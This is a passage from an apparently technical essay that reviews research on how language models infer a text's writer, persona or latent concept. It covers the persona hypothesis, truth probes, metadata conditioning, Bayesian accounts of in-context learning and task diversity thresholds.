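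janus also gives a reason for optimism. Most of the prompts that GPT-3 continues coherently never appeared in its training data, and it can handle them because language combines familiar parts in new ways. If this is true of prediction in general, a model trained on one writer might piece together a passable stranger from her vocabulary, her characters and her various styles. But GPT-3 learned from an enormous number of writers, so its success is weak evidence about a model that learned from one. Riechers and colleagues, whose theory covers only text like the training data, leave open how models adapt to anything else.

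An experiment on this would have to rule out simple copying. Transformers often develop induction heads, circuits that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it. After one mention of "Mr. Dursley", for example, they make "Dursley" more likely the next time "Mr." appears. A model trained on a single British novelist could use them to repeat a stranger's names and favourite phrases without inferring anything about the stranger.

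A more informative test would check for traits that the passage implies but does not contain. If the stranger writes "color", a model trained on many writers can infer that she is probably American and will say "elevator" instead of "lift". The novelist's own books may include Americans who take the elevator, but the novelist will have spelled the word "colour" even in their dialogue, so her books never pair "color" with "elevator".

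## The view that shared patterns among writers matter more than their number

On the third view, a model needs groups of writers who share sets of habits, and the number of writers matters less. For example, a model can learn to predict "elevator" from "color" only if people who write one also tend to write the other. A thousand writers who each chose their spelling and vocabulary at random would not teach it this link, however much they wrote.

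Joshi and colleagues developed this view to explain how models tell true statements from false ones. Web text contains both, mostly unlabeled, and no source is right about everything. A model therefore cannot learn truthfulness in general by copying one reliable writer. It would have to learn what a health agency that is right about vaccines has in common with a newspaper that is right about elections.

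### The persona hypothesis

Joshi and colleagues treat text as the result of two random draws. A persona gives rise to an agent, their word for a writer or other source, and the agent then produces text:

agent ~ p(agent | persona)

text ~ p(text | agent)

Agents from the same persona share features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. The first part of the hypothesis is that a model infers the persona from the context, represents it in its activations and writes accordingly. The second part is that the model can do this for truthfulness only if truthful agents share features in what they write.

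Suppose half of the writers in a corpus are careful and make true claims 90% of the time on every topic, while the other half are careless and do so only 10% of the time. If a new writer makes one true claim on each of three topics, that writer is almost certainly careful, so a claim on a fourth topic has about a 90% chance of being true.

In a second corpus, a separate coin toss decides whether each writer is 90% or 10% reliable on each topic. This corpus can have as many writers as the first and the same proportion of true claims. But a writer's true claims on three topics no longer help predict whether their claim on a fourth is true, so the best prediction stays at 50%. Another thousand such writers would not change that and would only give the model more to memorise, since with 20 topics it has to learn 20 separate facts about each writer instead of one.

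### Truthfulness in a tuned model

Joshi and colleagues tested the first part of the hypothesis on Alpaca, a model tuned to follow instructions, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions by Lin and colleagues that invite common misconceptions. A linear probe on Alpaca's activations could predict whether its answer would be true before the model had written any of it. The probe's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that allows for uneven classes, peaked at about 65%, which was better than guessing but far from reliable.

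They then trained Alpaca further on true answers to some of the questions and tested it on factually unrelated ones. The share of true answers rose from 39% to 74% according to an automatic judge, and from 32% to 58% according to human judges. Training on false answers lowered the automatic score to 10%. Training on ordinary trivia questions did not raise it, so practice at answering questions probably doesn't explain the gain.

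A simpler habit of answering "no" might explain part of this result. Many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that "no" is often the right answer. On a separate set of misconceptions, training on true answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error. Because Alpaca had also learned from ordinary web text, the researchers built their own corpus to test the second part of the hypothesis.

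### The arithmetic experiment

The corpus consists of equations written by imaginary agents. Each operator, a symbol that takes two numbers and returns a third, has two readings, and the researchers chose at random which one to call true. In the first test, both readings add the two numbers and a constant, but the constants differ. If the true reading adds 12 and the false one adds 45, applying the operator to 3 and 2 gives 17 under the true reading and 50 under the false one.

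Each equation begins with a token that names its agent. A truthful agent uses the true reading of an operator with probability between 0.8 and 1, and an untruthful agent does so with probability between 0 and 0.2. The researchers trained a four-layer transformer from scratch on these equations for 20,000 steps.

The researchers compared two corpora, each with four agents. In the first, agents A and B were truthful on every operator and agents C and D were untruthful on every operator, so the truthful agents formed a cluster. In the second, each agent was truthful on its own set of operators, and no two sets overlapped. They repeated the comparison with 8, 12, 16 and 20 operators.

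They then trained a linear probe to predict, from the model's activations at the equals sign, whether its answer would be true. They trained the probe on half of the operators and tested it on the other half, so memorising which agent was truthful on which operator would not help. The probe scored higher with the cluster for every number of operators. Without the cluster, its results also varied more from run to run.

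Both corpora had the same number of agents but different proportions of true equations. With the cluster, agents were truthful in half of all agent–operator pairs. If no two agents are truthful on the same operator, they can be truthful in at most a quarter of the pairs. This imbalance might explain some of the difference between the probes.

The second test is more convincing because it measures what the model itself predicts. It used seven agents and four operators, with more complicated readings. For one operator, the true reading was the first two digits of x + x, and the false reading was the last digit of x + y plus the first two digits of y. Agents A, B and C appeared in training with all four operators, but D, E, F and G appeared with only three. D was untruthful and G truthful on all three, while E and F were mixed.

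In the corpus with a cluster, A and B were truthful on all four operators and C was truthful on none. The model then favoured the true reading of the fourth operator for G and the false reading for D, although neither agent used that operator in the corpus. Its predictions for E and F varied more across the ten runs, which each used different randomly chosen operator definitions.

In the other corpus, A, B and C were each truthful on two operators, with little overlap. The model now tended to give G the false reading of the fourth operator, even though G had been truthful on the other three. Joshi and colleagues say the model was following whichever of A, B and C was most similar to G. That agent shared two of G's true readings but used the false reading of the fourth operator.

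The model still generalised without a cluster, but it did so from a chance resemblance between two agents. A model trained on writers with unrelated habits may therefore draw false conclusions about a new writer, rather than no conclusions.

Joshi and colleagues also examined how the model trained with a cluster chose its answers. They trained one probe to identify the true answer from the model's activations on the held-out operator, and another to identify the false one. The first probe was right 92% to 100% of the time, depending on the agent, and the second 79% to 96%. Control probes for the answers to unrelated operators reached at most 48%. The activations contained information about both answers whichever agent the equation named, which suggests that the model computes both and then selects one to suit the agent. The researchers did not test the selection step by editing the activations.

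### Why the number of writers can still matter

Both tests show that the structure of the variation matters. Because they held the number of agents constant, they cannot show that structure matters more than the number of writers.

The number is likely to matter because a model needs several examples to learn which traits go together. If an agent tossed a fair coin to choose a true or false reading for each of four operators, its readings would be all true or all false one time in eight. A single consistent agent is therefore weak evidence that truthfulness carries over from one operator to another. Three agents would all be consistent by chance only one time in 512. Real traits go together less consistently than these, so a model probably needs many more examples to learn them. Other experiments have directly varied the number of tasks in a corpus and found a threshold above which models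 handle new tasks differently.

The amount of text from a group may matter too. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) describes models trained on controlled mixtures of C4, a collection of relatively clean web text, and posts from 4chan, a forum known for offensive content. As the share of 4chan text grew, the base models wrote more toxic text. But when researchers edited the models' activations to steer them away from toxicity, the models trained on more 4chan text became less toxic. This fits the persona hypothesis, since a community with a strong shared habit seems to help a model represent that habit separately from everything else. However, adding 4chan posts also adds writers and subjects, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the shared habit.

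Varied writers can also be useful for reasons unrelated to personas. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on text by simulated experts, each with their own expertise, and identified several kinds of diversity in the data that help a model outperform its sources. But a model could outperform them by pooling what they know, without being able to write as any one of them.

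### Inferring the group without a label

The main weakness of the arithmetic experiment is that a token at the start of every equation identifies the agent, so the model can predict the agent's habits from the token without inferring who is writing. Deleting the token would not fix this, because each sequence contains only one equation, and the two numbers and the operator carry no information about the agent. A test of inference needs documents in which the same source makes at least two statements.

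Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, used documents of this kind, each with two statements, such as one giving a country's capital and one giving a person's nationality. With probability ρ both statements were true, and otherwise both answers were random. No token indicated which kind of document it was, so a model could distinguish the two kinds only by comparing the first statement with facts it had learned from other documents.

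Distinguishing true documents from false ones reduces a model's loss on the second answer by up to H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits, where ρ is the proportion of documents that are true. This is one bit when half of the documents are true, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even at 99%, a single-layer transformer learned the distinction. It memorised the facts within about 1,000 training batches. After about 7,500 batches, a linear probe could suddenly separate true documents from false ones. At roughly the same time, the model began to assign less probability to the correct second answer when the first was false.

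The fully trained models did not develop this encoding when every document was true, so some variation between documents seems necessary for them. But a simplified model, in which the researchers fixed the attention pattern in advance, learned to separate true from false even when trained only on true documents. The need for variation may therefore depend on the network's design as well as on the text.

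Ravfogel and colleagues assume that true statements tend to occur together, and they present this assumption as a simple way to quantify the persona hypothesis. It doesn't require a shared style, because the true documents have only their truth in common. Llama 3, a much larger model trained on ordinary text, behaved as the assumption predicts. The probability it assigned to the correct answer to a third question was about 4.6 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones.

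They also looked for the pattern in news articles, where pairs of events labelled "certain-false" occurred together twice as often as expected by chance. But these labels generally mark events that an article presents as not having happened. A reporter who writes that a strike was called off has made a true statement, so the count is poor evidence that unreliable claims cluster.

"True" means little more in these experiments than what the reliable sources agree on. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether models favour correct answers when no source is more reliable than another. Each mathematical problem in the corpus appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. In some corpora the errors were random, and in others they all followed one consistent false rule. Krestnikov measured the correct solution's share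 of the probability:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(falseᵢ))

where the sum covers every incorrect solution that the program could have generated. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its corpus would score 50%. With random errors, a model with 86 million weights scored 59%. With the consistent rule, it scored 49%, and models with up to 3 billion weights also stayed close to 50%. One false rule that altered only a single multiplication did lose out slightly to the correct answer, for reasons Krestnikov could not explain.

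This experiment addresses whether truth is easier to model than falsehood, a question that Joshi and colleagues left open, though it doesn't involve personas. Truth appears to have little or no advantage over an equally consistent falsehood. If so, a model could learn a persona as easily from a community of conspiracy theorists who agree with one another as from a community of scientists.

Most of these experiments use tiny models, but large models do seem able to infer a persona from unlabelled text. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) reports a test in which an instruction-tuned model read a list of first-person statements by one persona. The researchers described the model's activations as a weighted mixture of three directions, one for each of three personas. As the statements accumulated, the average weight on the correct persona reached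 0.96. The researchers could not compare these weights with the correct posterior, because nobody knows how common each persona was in the model's training text. Small models trained on known mixtures of text allow that comparison.

### Labelling sources during pretraining

If a corpus is useful because a model must infer each document's source, labelling the sources should change what the model learns. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text for the first 90% of training. They left the labels off for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion weights trained this way matched the average test score of an ordinary model trained on 50% more text.

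Replacing each domain with a random string gave the same average score, so the benefit came from knowing which documents belonged together rather than from the meaning of the name. This supports the view that grouping matters, but the groups need not correspond to writers. Wikipedia is a single domain with a huge number of contributors, and topic labels worked almost as well as domains.

The labels also let users choose a kind of source. On one common-sense test, the model answered 61% of questions correctly when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site and 54% when it began with 4chan's. Invented addresses such as factquizmaster.com also improved its results on some tests. The model had not been trained on documents from such a site, so it presumably relied on what similar names had in common, much as the arithmetic model did with agent G. However, Gao and colleagues ran each experiment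 only once.

Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, found that labels can also do harm. They generated strings of symbols from 32 artificial grammars. Each grammar was defined by five choices between two sets of rules, and a label could reveal none, one, three or all five of the choices. In the labelled corpora, half of the documents had their labels hidden. After training, the researchers gave the models the beginnings of new strings without labels and measured how often the models completed them grammatically.

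| Choices revealed by the label | 5-symbol prompt | 10-symbol prompt | 25-symbol prompt | 50-symbol prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| Five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

Probes gave a similar result. After five symbols, they could recover the grammar from the activations of the model trained without labels, but they did no better than chance on the models trained with labels that revealed three or five choices. With 50 or 100 symbols, the gap largely disappeared.

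Higuchi and colleagues explain this with the formula for a mixture of writers, replacing the writer with the label. A labelled document trains the model to continue the text when the label is known, but does not train it to infer the label from the text. This is good evidence that hiding the source can help a model learn to infer it. It supports the first view's emphasis on unlabelled text, although the hidden sources were grammars rather than people.

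The explanation is incomplete. A model that could not infer the grammar from five symbols should have predicted the next symbol less accurately, but on unlabelled test strings the average loss of the four models differed by less than 0.001 at every reported position, including early ones. Higuchi and colleagues suggest that the labelled models made up for this by continuing a text better once they had inferred its label, but it would be surprising if the two effects cancelled so exactly.

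The position of the label may also matter. *Beyond URLs* (2025) compares labels before the text with labels after it. A label at the end cannot help a model predict the document, but the model has to predict the label from the text, which trains it directly to infer the document's source or other properties. Training on unlabelled text encourages such inferences only when they improve the prediction of later words.

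## In-context learning after training on one latent concept

If a model learns to infer a document's source because its corpus has several sources, a model trained on only one source should not learn to do so. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) tested a version of this prediction in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They studied in-context learning, a model's ability to adapt to a task or pattern in its prompt without any change to its weights. In their theory, the hidden source is a "latent concept" rather than a person. In their survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2023) credit Xie, Liang and colleagues with the first Bayesian account of in-context learning.

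### Concepts and hidden Markov models

A hidden Markov model generates a sequence by moving between hidden states, each of which produces a visible token. The next state depends only on the current one, and a transition matrix lists the probability of moving from any state to any other. In a short biography, the hidden states might be "name", "nationality" and "occupation", and the visible words "Albert Einstein", "German" and "physicist".

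In the theory, a concept θ determines the transition matrix of a hidden Markov model. Each document starts with a random choice of concept, and the model then runs with that concept's matrix until the document ends. The probability of a document is therefore a mixture over concepts, just as it was a mixture over writers.

A prompt contains n examples of a task and then an unfinished one. After "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. Each example is k tokens long and follows the same concept, θ*, and its last token is the answer. A delimiter, such as a line break, separates the examples. A real biography rarely goes from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so the theory has to explain why a model can still complete such a prompt correctly.

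### When a prompt identifies its concept

By Bayes' rule, the odds of another concept θ against the correct one are

p(θ | prompt) / p(θ* | prompt) = [p(θ) / p(θ*)] · exp(n · rₙ(θ))

where rₙ(θ) is the logarithm of p(prompt | θ) / p(prompt | θ*), divided by n. If rₙ(θ) settles at a negative value, the odds fall towards zero as the number of examples grows. Each example provides evidence about the concept, but the unnatural joins between examples can mislead. The main theorem requires the evidence to be stronger for every incorrect θ:

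Σⱼ KLⱼ(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

The sum runs over the k tokens of an example. KLⱼ is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how much better the correct concept predicts the jth token than θ does, on average. The two ε terms limit how much an example's unusual starting state and the delimiters can mislead. If the condition holds, then as n grows,

argmax p(y | Sₙ, x) → argmax p_prompt(y | x)

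where Sₙ stands for the examples, x for the unfinished one and y for a possible answer. In words, the model's preferred answer becomes the one that is most likely under the task, so its error rate is as low as possible.

The theorem also assumes that the model has learned the distribution of its training documents perfectly and that the prompt's concept is one of those in the corpus. No concept may make delimiters much more likely than the others, and the prompt's concept must allow every transition between hidden states. Examples must begin in roughly the states that normally follow a delimiter.

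For concepts too similar to satisfy the condition, Xie and colleagues prove that the extra error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k. Confusing two such concepts adds little error because they make similar predictions.

If the corpus contains only one concept, there is no incorrect θ, so the condition holds automatically. The theory then predicts that the model will answer prompts from that concept as well as possible without needing several examples to identify the concept, but it guarantees nothing about prompts from other concepts.

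### The GINC experiments

Xie and colleagues tested the theory on GINC, a synthetic corpus with five concepts. It has 1,000 training documents of 10,240 tokens each, about 10 million tokens in all. Each hidden state pairs one of ten entities, which stand for people such as Einstein, with one of ten properties, such as nationality, and a table gives the token for each pair. The entity usually stays the same from one step to the next, while the property changes quickly. The concepts differ only in the transition matrix for properties.

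The researchers trained transformers based on GPT-2 and an LSTM, five times each, on versions of the corpus with vocabularies of 50, 100 and 150 tokens. They then tested the models on prompts with up to 64 examples. Accuracy rose with both the number and the length of the examples. With 64 examples of ten tokens each, the averages were:

| Model | Weights | 50-token vocabulary | 100-token vocabulary | 150-token vocabulary |
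|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 29 million | 60% | 67% | 93% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 85 million | 81% | 85% | 98% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 115 million | 85% | 89% | 98% |
| LSTM, 6 layers | 28 million | 96% | 96% | 99% |

The LSTM did best although it was the smallest model, perhaps because it works in a similar way to a hidden Markov model.

Three further experiments used the four-layer transformer and the 50-token vocabulary, the weakest combination in the table. In the first, the researchers trained the model on a single concept, and its accuracy stayed flat as they added examples to the prompt. In the second, they trained it on random transitions, which showed it every possible pair of adjacent tokens but no consistent concepts. In-context learning failed again, which supports the view that variety helps only when it has a structure the model can learn.

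The third experiment used prompts from five new concepts, and the model failed on these too. It could select a concept from its training but could not learn a new one from examples. Five training concepts may be too few, since models trained on far more tasks can depart from Bayesian inference over those tasks and solve new ones.

### What a model can infer with one concept

In the single-concept experiment, accuracy stayed flat as examples were added to the prompt. This seems to confirm that inference from the prompt disappears when the corpus has only one source. However, the theory also predicts flat accuracy, at a high level, if the prompts followed the concept the model was trained on, because the model then has no concept to identify. Xie and colleagues describe the result as a failure, which suggests that accuracy was low.

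Their description of the experiment does not specify which concepts the prompts followed. If they used the standard GINC prompts, about four in five came from concepts this model had not been trained on. The experiment would then largely repeat the test on new concepts. It would show that a model trained on one concept cannot follow another, but it would not show that the model no longer infers anything from context.

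A model trained on one concept probably still infers which entity a document is currently about. The entity usually stays the same at the next step, so inferring it improves the model's predictions. The experiment could not detect this because it measured only whether more examples improved the answers. The model's loss at each position in an ordinary document would be a better measure.

Riechers and colleagues made that measurement on other single sources. One process never produces two 1s in a row, so a predictor needs only the previous token, and the loss falls once and then stays level. Another requires the last five tokens, and the loss reaches its lowest level after five. In a process with a longer memory, the loss keeps falling, but exponentially fast. Riechers and colleagues associate the slower, power-law decline often seen in language models with corpora containing several separate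 sources.

A corpus with one concept therefore removes only one kind of inference. The experiment also compares one concept with five, so it cannot show whether two would be enough.

### How quickly a model can tell concepts apart

The theorem by Xie and colleagues describes the limit of infinitely many examples. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, worked out how quickly a prompt identifies its concept, and their proof does not require hidden Markov models. Leaving aside the effect of the delimiters, the most similar incorrect concept φ loses out to the correct one, φ*, at a rate of roughly

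p(prompt | φ) / p(prompt | φ*) ≈ exp(−n · Δ)

where Δ is the divergence between the two per example. The ratio falls exponentially in both the number of examples and the divergence, so a small divergence has to be made up for with many examples.

The barrister who picks "whilst" 90% of the time and the blogger who picks it 10% of the time have a divergence of 1.76 per choice, using natural logarithms. On average, three choices are enough to make the correct writer 100 times as likely as the other. If the two pick "whilst" 55% and 45% of the time, the divergence is only 0.02, and reaching the same confidence takes about 230 choices. For writers this similar, halving the difference between them roughly quadruples the text needed.

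Real writers differ in many habits at once, and the evidence adds up if the habits are independent. If each choice were as uninformative as the second pair's, a page with a hundred choices would still provide, on average, slightly more evidence than a single choice by the original barrister. A long passage can therefore identify a writer even when no single phrase in it would.

The formal guarantee is much less generous than this calculation. It requires

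Δ > 8 · log(1 / (c₁ · c₂))

where c₁ is 1 if the text on either side of a delimiter is independent and smaller otherwise, and c₂ is a lower limit on the probability of every token. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, c₂ cannot exceed 1/50,000, so the divergence has to be more than about 87 per example. The second pair of writers would reach that only if each example contained over 4,000 choices. The condition is sufficient rather than necessary, but it means that the theorem does not cover similar writers and short passages.

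Wies and colleagues also prove that a prompt still identifies the task when its labels are randomly flipped, because the inputs are also evidence of the task. They conclude that in-context learning is more about identifying a known task than learning a new one. By analogy, a passage's vocabulary could identify a kind of writer even if its claims were random.

Confusing similar writers can also do more harm than confusing similar concepts. Xie and colleagues show that confusing similar concepts does little harm, but they assume that the test example is of the same kind as the examples before it. Two cooks may write almost identical recipes and disagree completely about vaccination. The recipes give a model little reason to prefer one cook over the other, and choosing the wrong one does harm only when the subject changes.

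### From concepts to personas

A concept resembles a writer in the ways that matter for the mathematics, since it affects the whole document, has no label, and the earlier text provides evidence about it. But a concept in GINC is closer to a genre or a document format than to a person, because it determines the order in which properties appear, as an encyclopedia's conventions determine whether a nationality comes before an occupation.

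All five concepts share the same table of entities and properties, so GINC contains no disagreement about facts. If the table lists Einstein as German, he is German under every concept. GINC therefore does not test whether a model can infer beliefs, which were the only difference between the writers in Andreas's encyclopedia.

A concept also has no aims. The theory does not limit what the hidden states represent, so a state could in principle record that a writer wants a refund and has not yet asked for it, but the states in GINC record only an entity and a property. A model can succeed on this corpus without planning towards the end of a document or recognising that a writer has planned.

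The concept also stays fixed throughout a document. A person may change her mind halfway through an essay or quote an opponent at length, and a forum thread has a new writer every few lines. Movements between hidden states can represent such changes, but the concept then describes the whole thread rather than any of the people in it.

Xie and colleagues also generated the concepts independently, so a model could not learn anything about the fifth from the other four. This may be another reason the model failed on new concepts. People's traits, in contrast, tend to occur together. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model could handle some new concepts if concepts had separate parts, such as meaning and syntax, that it could recombine.

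These differences limit what the single-concept experiment can show about a corpus by one author. An author who writes biographies, recipes and letters of complaint uses several concepts in this sense, so training on one concept restricts the data much more than training on one author does. Many authors may also share a single concept, as when a thousand clerks fill in the same form.

### Are real models Bayesian?

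The theory describes an ideal predictor, and real models may not update as one would. Xie and colleagues did one small check on GPT-3. When they used longer examples in the prompts, its accuracy on a sentence-completion test rose from 69.8% to 70.7%, which is the direction the theory predicts. Repeating the short examples instead did not help.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested models more strictly, using the martingale property. Suppose a drug company knows the results of the first 50 patients in a trial and asks a model to predict the rest. If the order of the patients is irrelevant, the prediction for patient 51 should match the prediction for patient 100. In general,

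p(Zₙ₊₁ = z | Z₁ … Zₙ) = p(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | Z₁ … Zₙ)

for every k. A model that breaks this rule changes its own prediction, on average, by generating imaginary patients and then reading them.

Falck and colleagues gave GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral models sequences such as 50 tosses of a biased coin. When the models generated 25 more tosses, most stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor, but they left that range more often when they generated 100. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on a list of patients' symptoms and diagnoses. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

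A small chance of error at each step may explain part of the result for long sequences, since, as Falck and colleagues point out, a model with such a chance will probably go wrong eventually. If the chance is 1% per step, the chance of at least one error is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. On the coin tosses, the largest GPT-3 model and Mistral behaved most like a Bayesian predictor. Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may account for the poorer results of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so post-training may have caused some of the failures.

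The test also assumes that order does not matter, which is rarely true of text. In the biographies that Xie and colleagues describe, a nationality follows a name and an occupation follows the nationality, so even a perfect Bayesian predictor would fail the test on them. Falck and colleagues chose data for which order is irrelevant, but a model trained on web pages might reasonably assign some probability to a pattern in a long list of 0s and 1s. This defends the claim that the model is Bayesian, but almost any predictor is Bayesian under some choice of hidden variables, so the claim means little unless its supporters specify which ones.

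Later studies measured how far models depart from a Bayesian predictor. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that models are not exactly Bayesian, since reordering the examples changes the predictions, but find that this adds little loss in simple cases. After 256 random binary symbols, the extra loss was 0.020 bits per prediction for a version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights and 0.011 bits for one with 14 billion. They had first mixed 1% of random guessing into the models' probabilities, which limits the penalty for overconfidence.

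*BayesBench* (2026) reports larger errors from a test in which models received coin tosses one at a time in a conversation and predicted the next. Their predictions usually moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones frequently moved towards 0% or 100% when the evidence did not justify it. The wording of the task may explain some of these errors. A tuned model asked to predict the next toss may be giving its best guess instead of a probability, and the best guess for a coin that favours heads is always "heads".

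*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) attributes most departures from Bayesian updating to badly calibrated starting beliefs, which it finds models broadly update correctly. A strong initial belief that coins are fair would explain why the smaller models in *BayesBench* moved too little, but not why the larger ones were overconfident.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, repeated the martingale test on ordinary multiple-choice questions. An instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 model answered the same question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in context. Its average probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then stabilised. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that stable averages are necessary for the martingale property but do not prove it. A model that had begun to copy its earlier answers could also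 produce stable averages.

Small transformers trained on a known mixture come much closer to the ideal. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, trained one on tosses of coins whose biases were spread evenly between 0 and 1. They then had it continue a sequence many times and recorded the proportion of heads in each completed sequence. The spread of these proportions shows the model's posterior over the coin's bias. A single prediction can't show this, because two people may both give heads a 50% chance when one thinks the coin is fair and the other thinks it is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. After 5 heads in 32 tosses, the model's posterior closely matched the correct one. With an empty prompt, the method also recovered the even spread of biases used in training.

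Even a perfect match would not show that a model represents the coin. If all biases are equally likely, the correct probability of heads on the next toss after h heads in t tosses is (h + 1) / (t + 2). A program that counted heads and applied this formula would pass all of these coin tests, including the one by Aswadi and colleagues, without representing a coin.

Simulation could depend on inferring the writer even if the model's updating is not exactly Bayesian, as long as it improves predictions. If the errors reported in *BayesBench* carry over from coins to writers, a smaller model might keep to an average voice for too long, and a larger one might settle on a stereotype after a few sentences.

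## How many sources a model needs before it can follow a new one

The model that Xie and colleagues trained on five concepts failed on prompts from new concepts. Training it on more concepts might only have given it a longer list to choose from, so that it could follow a new source only if that source resembled one on the list. But a model trained on enough sources might learn a method that works for sources it has never seen. To find out which happens, researchers have to vary the number of sources in the training data and test the model on sources outside it.

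Raventós, Paul and colleagues studied this with linear regression in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023). The problem is simple enough that they could calculate the best possible predictions and compare a trained transformer's predictions with them.

### Choosing a known source or estimating a new one

In place of a writer, each sequence has a hidden task, which is a list of eight numbers called w. The model reads up to 16 examples. Each example has eight random inputs, x, and a target, y, which is the sum of the inputs multiplied by the numbers in w, plus random noise with a variance of 0.25:

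y = w · x + noise

The sequence doesn't include w, so the model has to predict each target from the inputs and the earlier examples. Before training, the researchers drew M tasks at random from a bell curve. Every training sequence used one of these tasks with new inputs and noise. They then tested the model on newly drawn tasks.

They compared it with two ideal predictors. The first, which I will call the choosing predictor, knows the M training tasks and only has to work out which one is in use. It averages them, giving each task a weight that depends on how well it fits the examples so far:

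weight of wᵢ ∝ exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ · xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. These weights are a posterior over sources, like the one over the barrister and the blogger.

The other predictor is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that estimates w directly from the examples and pulls the estimate slightly towards zero to allow for noise:

w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where X contains the inputs so far, y the targets and I is the identity matrix. This formula has no list of tasks in it. It gives the best possible predictions when the task could be any draw from the bell curve.

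Suppose there is only one input, which always equals 1, and the two training tasks multiply it by 1 and by 3. A new task multiplies it by 5, and the first four targets all happen to be exactly 5. The choosing predictor assigns almost all the probability to a multiplier of 3, because 3 fits better than 1. More examples raise that probability, but the prediction stays near 3. Ridge regression predicts 4.7 after four examples and 4.9 after 16.

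On the training tasks, however, the choosing predictor has the lowest possible average loss for every M, so the training objective does not favor ridge regression.

### The task diversity threshold

The main transformer had eight layers and trained on 128 million sequences. With up to about 64 training tasks, it behaved like the choosing predictor, accurate on those tasks and poor on new ones. With more tasks, its errors on new tasks fell towards those of ridge regression. The choosing predictor also improves on new tasks as its list grows, because a longer list is more likely to contain a similar task. But the transformer improved much faster, so a longer list cannot explain the whole gain.

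Raventós and colleagues then increased the number of training sequences while keeping the tasks the same. With up to 16,384 tasks (2¹⁴), the extra sequences moved the model away from ridge regression, as they ought to if more practice on the same tasks makes a model rely on them more. With 32,768 tasks (2¹⁵) or more, extra sequences moved the model closer to ridge regression, on both the training tasks and new ones, even though it could have reached a lower training loss by choosing from the list of training tasks. The researchers call the number of tasks at which the direction changes the "task diversity threshold".

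They considered whether the model might be storing a blurred version of the list because it couldn't keep thousands of tasks apart. A blurred list would do better on new tasks than an exact one because it covers some of the gaps between the known tasks. They calculated the predictions of a list with the best possible amount of blurring, and the transformer still did better.

The threshold depends on both the model and the problem. For a smaller, four-layer transformer, it was between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, about an eighth as many as for the eight-layer model. Making the small model deeper or wider raised the threshold, but widening the eight-layer model did not. A larger model may be able to store a longer list of tasks, and so need more tasks before it stops relying on the list. Weight decay, a common technique that pulls a model's weights towards zero during training, lowered the threshold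 but made the predictions worse. The threshold also rose roughly in proportion to the length of w, from about 2¹⁴ tasks for eight numbers to about 2¹⁶ for 32. This increase is modest compared with that in the number of tasks needed to cover the whole space, which grows exponentially.

### Why a model would learn the general method

If choosing from the list always gives a lower training loss, we need some other reason for a model to learn the general method. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, propose that it is simpler. They studied regression, a classification problem and a guessing game in which each sequence consists of balls drawn from one of many urns, each with its own mix of colours. In all three, they describe a transformer's predictions as a weighted average of a choosing predictor and a general one. The weights depend on

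log(weight of choosing / weight of general) = γ · N¹⁻ᵅ · ΔL − ΔC

where N is the amount of training, ΔL is how much lower the choosing predictor's loss is on the training tasks, and ΔC is how much more complex it is. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. A list of 1,000 urns takes up more space than a list of ten, but the rule for estimating the contents of an unknown urn stays the same length.

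Adding tasks increases ΔC and can reduce ΔL, because the two predictors begin to agree. Both changes favour the general method. More training has the opposite effect, because the first term grows with N. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted γ, α and a third number that sets how heavily complexity counts. The fitted formula closely reproduced the transformers' predictions, with an average R² of 0.97 for regression. But they chose problems in which two predictors explain nearly everything a model does, which is unlikely to be true of ordinary text.

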